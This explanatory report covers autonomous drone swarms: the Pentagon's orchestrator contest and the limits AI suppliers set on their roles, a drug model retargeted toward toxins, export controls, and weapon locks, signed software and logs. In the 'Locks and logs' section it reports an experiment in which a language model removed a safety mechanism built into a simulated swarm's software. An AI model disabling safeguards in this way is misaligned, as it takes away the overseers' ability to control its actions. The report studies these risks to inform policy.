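Even a filmed test can leave it unclear who chose the targets. On 8 January 2026 the Pentagon ran an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which a leader drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said the leader "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI (*DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, 2026). The swarm looks like an autonomous weapon if the narrator is right, but on Auterion's account it carried out a person's choice of specific targets. The video would look the same in both cases, and the Kargu-2 raised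 the same difficulty.

### The Pentagon's swarm-control contest

A few days after that test, the Pentagon launched a contest for software that lets one person direct many uncrewed vehicles. Its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into machine actions (DIU, 2026).

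The US military's earlier swarm events involved simpler behaviour. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), one used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another used choreographed movements. The new software has to work with different types of vehicle from different makers, on land, at sea and in the air.

This is the closest real counterpart to a controller that serves many tasks. An orchestrator that can send any vehicle anywhere could position relay drones and attack drones on the same day. Unlike the relay swarm in the example, which was converted for combat, it has a military purpose from the beginning. A senior official said at the launch that it would directly affect the "lethality and effectiveness" of the vehicles.

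The contest moves towards targeting over five phases, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The first phase involves only software, and live vehicles come later. Subsequent phases add "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". "Termination" could mean the end of a drone's flight, but a drone that explodes on impact ends its flight by attacking.

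A company can't wait to enter at the stage that suits it, because DIU selects competitors only before the first stage and each must complete one stage to reach the next. A supplier that wants to provide only coordination can leave before targeting begins or take a narrow role in another company's bid. But the coordination software it helped to build may continue without it.

The guidance for competitors also covers lost radio links. The orchestrator must keep working when communications are intermittent and show operators realistically what they can still control. One sample command tells vehicles to hold position and save power "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". If the link fails after a commander gives that order, the vehicles may respond an hour later to whatever the software interprets as a "threat".

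By 19 November 2026 the Pentagon had announced progress but hadn't published any results. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) repeats the Pentagon's promise to publish them when the contest ends. Targeting is part of the plan, but the public doesn't know whether any competitor's software has reached that stage, let alone worked.

### What the suppliers would and wouldn't do

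Several well-known AI companies took part or tried to, and they set different limits on their work. Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg and from documents its reporters reviewed.

| Company | Reported part in the contest | Reported limit or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Translating voice commands, as a partner in two selected bids | No operation of the swarm, weapons integration or targeting authority |
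| Anthropic | Translating a commander's intent and coordinating the drones | No autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, and the Pentagon didn't select the bid |
| SpaceX and xAI | Work across the whole project | No similar limit reported |
| Google | A selected bid | Withdrew on 11 February |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that any support OpenAI provided would stay within its usage policies. Anthropic offered to do more of the coordination but excluded targeting. One person familiar with the bid said Anthropic didn't think this crossed its red line against "fully autonomous weapons", because a human could still monitor the system and stop it.

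The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* contrasts OpenAI's narrow role with the wider one of SpaceX and xAI. It also reports that several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translating commands and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour, so suppliers weren't the only ones concerned about what it should be allowed to do.

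Google left the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that the official reason was a lack of "resourcing". The order of events doesn't prove that the review caused the withdrawal, though it may have.

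Restricting the model to translation is clearer than promising to avoid harmful uses, because engineers can check which part of the software calls the supplier's model. But translating an order can affect who gets attacked. If a commander says "stop anything that crosses the ridge", the model could translate "stop" as follow, block or shoot, and "anything" could include a rescue helicopter. Another program may select the target, but it will use the instructions the model wrote. It would be safer to require the commander to confirm the translated targets, area and time limit before the drones receive them.

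These limits also cover only the supplier's own part of the system. OpenAI can refuse to let its model choose targets, but another company can add a program that does. The contest's later stages can't succeed unless somebody provides targeting, and the Pentagon can choose a supplier that doesn't object.

A customer as large as the Pentagon can also resist a supplier's conditions. According to BGR, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's demand for guarantees about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ended its contract. Anthropic sued. Separately, The Intercept (2026) reported that Pentagon contract papers called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The papers didn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing, so they don't show that the Pentagon wanted help with targeting.

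### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

Drug discovery offers a well-known case of useful software that became dangerous when its users changed the objective. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a model that the researchers' company used to propose new medicines. The model scored candidate molecules higher for predicted useful effects and lower for predicted toxicity. As an experiment, the researchers made it favour toxicity. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules.

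As with the swarm controller, people kept a general method but rewarded a different result, and the computing took little time. Years of harmless use would not have revealed how the software would behave if it were rewarded for something else.

But the drug model was much closer to its harmful use than a relay swarm is to combat. It could already estimate toxicity, because a company that makes medicines has to avoid it. In simplified form, its users only had to change its score from usefulness minus toxicity to usefulness plus toxicity.

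The relay reward includes no estimate of harm that someone could reverse. Reversing the signs of both its terms would teach the drones to fly away from the phones. A fighting swarm needs a new reward and capable opponents to train against. Toxicity is easier to optimise for because a molecule's target doesn't adapt as an opponent does.

Both projects then need physical work. A chemist would have to make the proposed molecule and test the prediction, while a drone developer needs aircraft, suitable sensors and weapons. After that, the swarm may be easier to expand, because copying a working combat policy to another thousand suitably armed drones takes only a file transfer, whereas every new batch of poison takes more ingredients and chemistry.

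## Which limits hold if the software can be retrained?

Limits on weapon hardware and on the use of force hold up best because they apply whatever software the drones run. Limits on the network designs hold up worst, since these are already published and rescue swarms use them too. Restrictions on combat-trained weights or target-recognition software could slow a group with little expertise, but a skilled army can train its own. None of these limits can fully restrain an owner who controls the aircraft, the software and the records.

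### Seven places to attach a limit

A rule could apply at any point between the published paper and the attack itself.

| Where the limit applies | What it would stop | Lawful work it would burden | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published designs | Very little, since copies already exist | Research on relays, rescue and mapping | Yes for publications, no for private copies |
| Trained weights | The spread of finished combat policies | Little, if it covers only combat weights | Only with the file and a suitable simulator |
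| Combat simulators and data | Some development of reliable combat policies | Games, pilot training and defence research | Hardly, because they run on ordinary computers |
| Target-recognition software | Attacks on particular kinds of target | Searches for missing people, traffic counts | Partly, by testing it on images |
| Link between controller and weapon | A controller firing by itself | Some delivery drones | Yes, by opening the aircraft |
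| Order to engage | Attacks that no person has approved | Defence against very fast missiles | Rarely, and mostly from the army's records |
| Conduct of the mission | Attacks outside a set area, time or target type | Operations in which conditions change quickly | Partly, after an attack |

A ban on designs would have to cover mathematics that students learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, includes a formula for attention between neighbouring drones much like the one in the relay controller.

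Other civilian projects use closely related methods. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) uses attention between neighbouring drones for search and rescue, and *Shared Backbone PPO for Multi-UAV Communication Coverage with Connection Preservation* (2026) trains a shared policy for drones that provide communications. A rule broad enough to cover the layout by Fan and colleagues would probably cover both.

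A limit on trained weights would work better, provided it covers only weights trained to fight. Stopping the spread of those weights would hold back a militia or small army that can't train its own, but not a state with good engineers.

A trustworthy combat simulator is harder to obtain than the network, which is a reason to control simulators. But a crude simulator is little more than a computer game, and realistic ones depend on data from real fights, which armies already have reasons to keep secret.

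Target-recognition software determines what an armed swarm can attack, but limiting all software that finds people would also affect rescuers. Software that detects a person on a roof in a flooded valley could also detect that person for an attack. A rule could instead cover only software trained to recognise uniforms or military vehicles, which rescuers rarely need. But that software also helps a weapon avoid civilians, so restricting it could leave a careless army with a swarm that is more likely to attack them.

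The link between controller and weapon is the equipment that lets a computer release a bomb or set off a warhead. Few civilian drones need similar equipment, and an inspector can find it by opening the aircraft. The distinction is imperfect, because a drone that delivers medicine also has a release mechanism, and someone could load it with a grenade.

Retraining the software doesn't affect rules on the order to engage or on how the mission is conducted. But the army that has to obey these rules also enforces them, and outsiders usually learn of a breach only after an attack, if at all.

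### Export controls on swarming

Export controls already restrict some swarm software, even for drones that carry no weapon. Exporters need a licence to send certain items, or certain information about them, abroad. The two main US lists are the State Department's US Munitions List, which covers military items, and the Commerce Department's list, which covers many civilian items with possible military uses.

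The U.S. Munitions List includes drone flight control systems "with swarming capability", according to the July 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The entry describes drones that interact without human input to avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment", or, "if weaponized, coordinate targeting".

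The words "if weaponized" imply that the rest of the description also applies to unarmed drones. The entry also lacks the phrase "specially designed", which restricts some neighbouring entries to parts made for listed military aircraft. A finished relay swarm could therefore need a State Department licence, because it flies without human input, has to avoid collisions and moves when the phones move. The exporter's best defence is that relay drones spread out over a valley rather than fly in formation. An exporter who isn't sure can ask the department for a formal ruling.

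US export law, like the Chair's statement on autonomous weapons, classifies a system by its capability, but the relevant capability is coordination rather than attack. A relay swarm can therefore fall outside the international description of an autonomous weapon and still count as a military item under US export law. A combat controller would be even more likely to count as one, because another entry covers flight control that changes course by itself to reduce the risk from hostile threats.

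The Munitions List also applies at other points in the table, since it covers weapon racks, fire control computers, the units that connect an aircraft to its weapons, and software that can simulate battle management or the effects of listed weapons. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also lists radar with automatic target recognition, but that entry doesn't cover cameras. The simulation entry might not cover a simulated battle as abstract as DroneCombat. A note on training equipment excludes combat games that contain no real equipment signatures or controlled tactics, and the same reasoning would apply to DroneCombat.

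The wording on swarming is the same in the 2022 and 2026 texts, but it may change. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) describes the list as reserved for items that give a "critical military or intelligence advantage", apart from firearms. The 2025 revision removed some anti-jamming antennas from the list, partly because their civilian use was growing. If relay and rescue swarms become common, their makers could ask for them to be removed too.

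The Commerce Department's entry for non-military drones covers those that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also stay stable in gusts of about 46 km/h. It doesn't mention swarming. According to the Federal Register (2026), exporters have not needed a licence since January to send the second, shorter-range kind to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. A relay drone with a 45-minute battery could therefore be easy to export as an aircraft, while its swarm controller still needed a State Department licence.

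The EU appears to have no equivalent of the American swarming entry. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) implements controls agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar groups. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes the November 2025 changes, which include nothing on swarming. They add "algorithms" to the definition of technical data, but this affects only technology connected to a listed item. *Check your material master*, a summary of the November 2026 update by the trade-software company AEB, doesn't mention drones.

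The Wassenaar Arrangement's separate *Munitions List* (2022) covers drones only if they were designed or modified for military use, so a swarm built for flood relief should fall outside it. It would be hard to get international agreement on a new entry for swarming. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that Russia has obstructed updates since 2022 and that some EU states have adopted national lists in response. Members still updated the lists in 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*.

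EU exporters may need a licence even for an unlisted item because of its intended use. Bulgaria's rules, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), refer to the conditions in the EU regulation, one of which is military use in a country under an arms embargo. This purpose test could block the sale of relay software to an embargoed army but allow its sale to a relief agency. The test depends on what the exporter and the authorities know about the buyer's plans.

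### What publication changes

Publishing a design largely removes it from US export controls. The arms regulations, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, treat software directly related to a listed item as technical data, but they exclude public-domain information and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. Sending public information to an embargoed country may still require a licence, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*. In most of the world, an engineer can therefore read the paper by Fan and colleagues and rebuild the layout without asking permission.

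Unpublished work has less protection from export controls. The Commerce rules quoted by Oklahoma State University exempt software that comes from fundamental research if the researchers are free to publish it. Under the arms regulations, university research no longer counts as fundamental if the researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the government funds it and controls access to the results (CustomsMobile reprints the clause). The arms exemption covers only accredited universities and colleges in the United States, according to University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*. That could matter to a partnership like the one between Illinois and Boeing, since Boeing isn't a university.

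Export-control exemptions cover research results, not equipment or services, according to guidance from the University of Mississippi. A professor could publish a swarm layout freely but might need a licence to send a controlled drone to a colleague abroad or to train foreign engineers to use it. Export controls therefore restrict equipment and hands-on help more than ideas, which is sensible because the layout is the easy part of building a combat swarm. But the controls don't stop an army from retraining software in its own country.

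### Locks and logs

A manufacturer can also build limits into the aircraft. One option is to put weapon release on a separate hardware circuit that needs its own authorisation, so that the swarm controller can fly the drone and propose a target but can't fire by itself. A badly trained policy may then fly the drone to the wrong place, but the weapon won't fire without that authorisation. On a drone that attacks by exploding, the circuit has to control the arming of the warhead, because the flight itself delivers the weapon.

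Signed mission software limits what the controller will run. A digital signature is a code calculated from a file with a secret key. The drone checks the signature before it runs the file, and changing even one digit of the file makes the check fail. An army could sign a trained policy together with its mission limits, such as targeting only hostile drones over a particular valley for one hour. A unit in the field then couldn't replace relay weights with combat weights without the key holder's approval. The signature proves only who approved the file, so a bad policy can still pass the check.

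Logs record which software each drone ran, what orders it received and what its sensors detected. They can't stop an attack, though people may behave more carefully if they expect an investigation. A drone that explodes destroys its log, so it has to send the important entries elsewhere first, which is difficult when an enemy is jamming the link.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues provides some indirect evidence for keeping safeguards separate from the controller. The language model removed a mechanism that was part of the swarm's replaceable software, and a separate circuit would have survived the rewrite. But the robots were unarmed and simulated, and nobody was trying to defeat a lock, so we can infer little from the result about how weapon locks would perform in a war.

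All these measures work better against a thief, a careless technician or a disobedient unit than against the owner. An army that holds the signing key can approve any file. It can also replace the release circuit and delete the logs. Dividing control would help. For example, the manufacturer could hold one key, the defence ministry could hold another, and an independent body could keep copies of the logs. Many armies would refuse, because they would need someone else's permission to change their own weapons during a war.

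Hardware locks at least slow such a change. If removing one takes two hours per drone, converting 1,000 drones takes 2,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 50 technicians. Removing a software lock might take only one decision by the person with the key, after which the new file can go to every drone at once.

### Two identical aircraft

Suppose an inspector finds two identical armed drones in a hangar. One runs relay software and fires only when a person chooses the target, while the other runs a combat policy and can find its own targets. The inspector can't tell which is which from the outside, and the owner could swap their software after the inspection.

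The inspector could ask for a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software. Matching fingerprints would show that a drone runs the same file as one that reviewers had tested, without revealing the file to the inspector. But the drone's own computer normally reports the fingerprint, so the inspector must trust the other side's equipment. The fingerprint is also useful only if reviewers tested the original file thoroughly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends removing, delaying and corrupting the messages between agents during tests, because learned communication may fail in conditions that differ from training. A swarm that passes with perfect radio links could behave differently under jamming.

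Random checks are much less useful for software than for hardware. Suppose five drones in a fleet of 20 can attack autonomously and the inspector examines four at random. The chance of missing all five is

(15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 0.28

so the inspector has a 72% chance of finding at least one. If autonomous attack requires a special part that takes two hours to remove, an hour's notice of the visit barely changes this figure. If it requires only a file, the owner can load relay software onto all 20 drones before the inspector arrives, and the chance falls to almost zero.

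Physical limits are easier to verify than limits on software. An inspector can count aircraft, look for weapon mounts and confirm that a relief agency's drones have no weapon-release circuit. It is harder to verify that an armed drone is not autonomous, because a remote pilot and an autonomous controller can use the same weapon. Rival states would probably have to rely on evidence gathered after the drone is used, such as wreckage, intercepted signals and video. Such evidence may settle little, as the case of the Kargu-2 in Libya suggests.

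A government can check its own contractor's software much more thoroughly than other states can. It can demand the weights, training records and simulator, keep the signing key, and refuse to pay if the fingerprints don't match. So software limits can work as part of a national review even when other states cannot verify them.

### Limits on use, limits on development, or a ban

The case for limiting use is that a weapon harms people when someone uses it, not when someone trains a network. These limits also still apply after the software is retrained, and they do not restrict civilian researchers.

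Limits on use have a serious weakness. A state could build 1,000 armed drones and relax their mission limits on the first day of a war, and no outsider could prevent it. The rule against attacking civilians has a similar weakness, since it depends on military discipline and later investigation, but few people would abandon it for that reason.

Limits on design and development, which the CCW expert group removed from its September text, would apply earlier than limits on use. A developer may discover in simulation that a policy mistakes ambulances for military trucks, while the error is still easy to fix and has hurt nobody. The developer can also choose sensors and a reward function that make the swarm easier to control, which a commander can't do later.

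Opponents answer that the burden would fall mainly on honest laboratories, while a secret programme could train its policy on a few ordinary computers. This objection is convincing for network layouts and general coordination software, but much less so for projects already intended to produce a weapon, because a duty to test combat policies and keep their training records would not burden a relief agency. National reviews and suppliers' terms of use can already impose some of these duties, but they vary by country and contract.

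Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) goes further, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and rules on meaningful human control for the rest. It warns that the talks' growing focus on legal compliance could sideline the broader importance of human control. With a ban, commanders and lawyers would not have to judge, mission by mission, whether a machine can tell a surrendering soldier from one who is still fighting.

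The best objection to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people is that a swarm built to attack vehicles could attack people after a change of recognition software, and an inspector might never know. Vehicles also have people inside them, so negotiators would have to decide what "targeting people" means. But a ban could change behaviour without perfect verification. A manufacturer couldn't advertise a mode for attacking people, as STM does for the Kargu-2, and a military lawyer would have a simple reason to reject one. After an attack, investigators would have to prove that the weapon had selected a person by itself, which is hard, but they wouldn't also have to prove that the expected civilian harm was excessive.

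A ban would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States and Russia both oppose new binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and describes a way to start negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if at least 65 members agree, a conference open to all states negotiates it.
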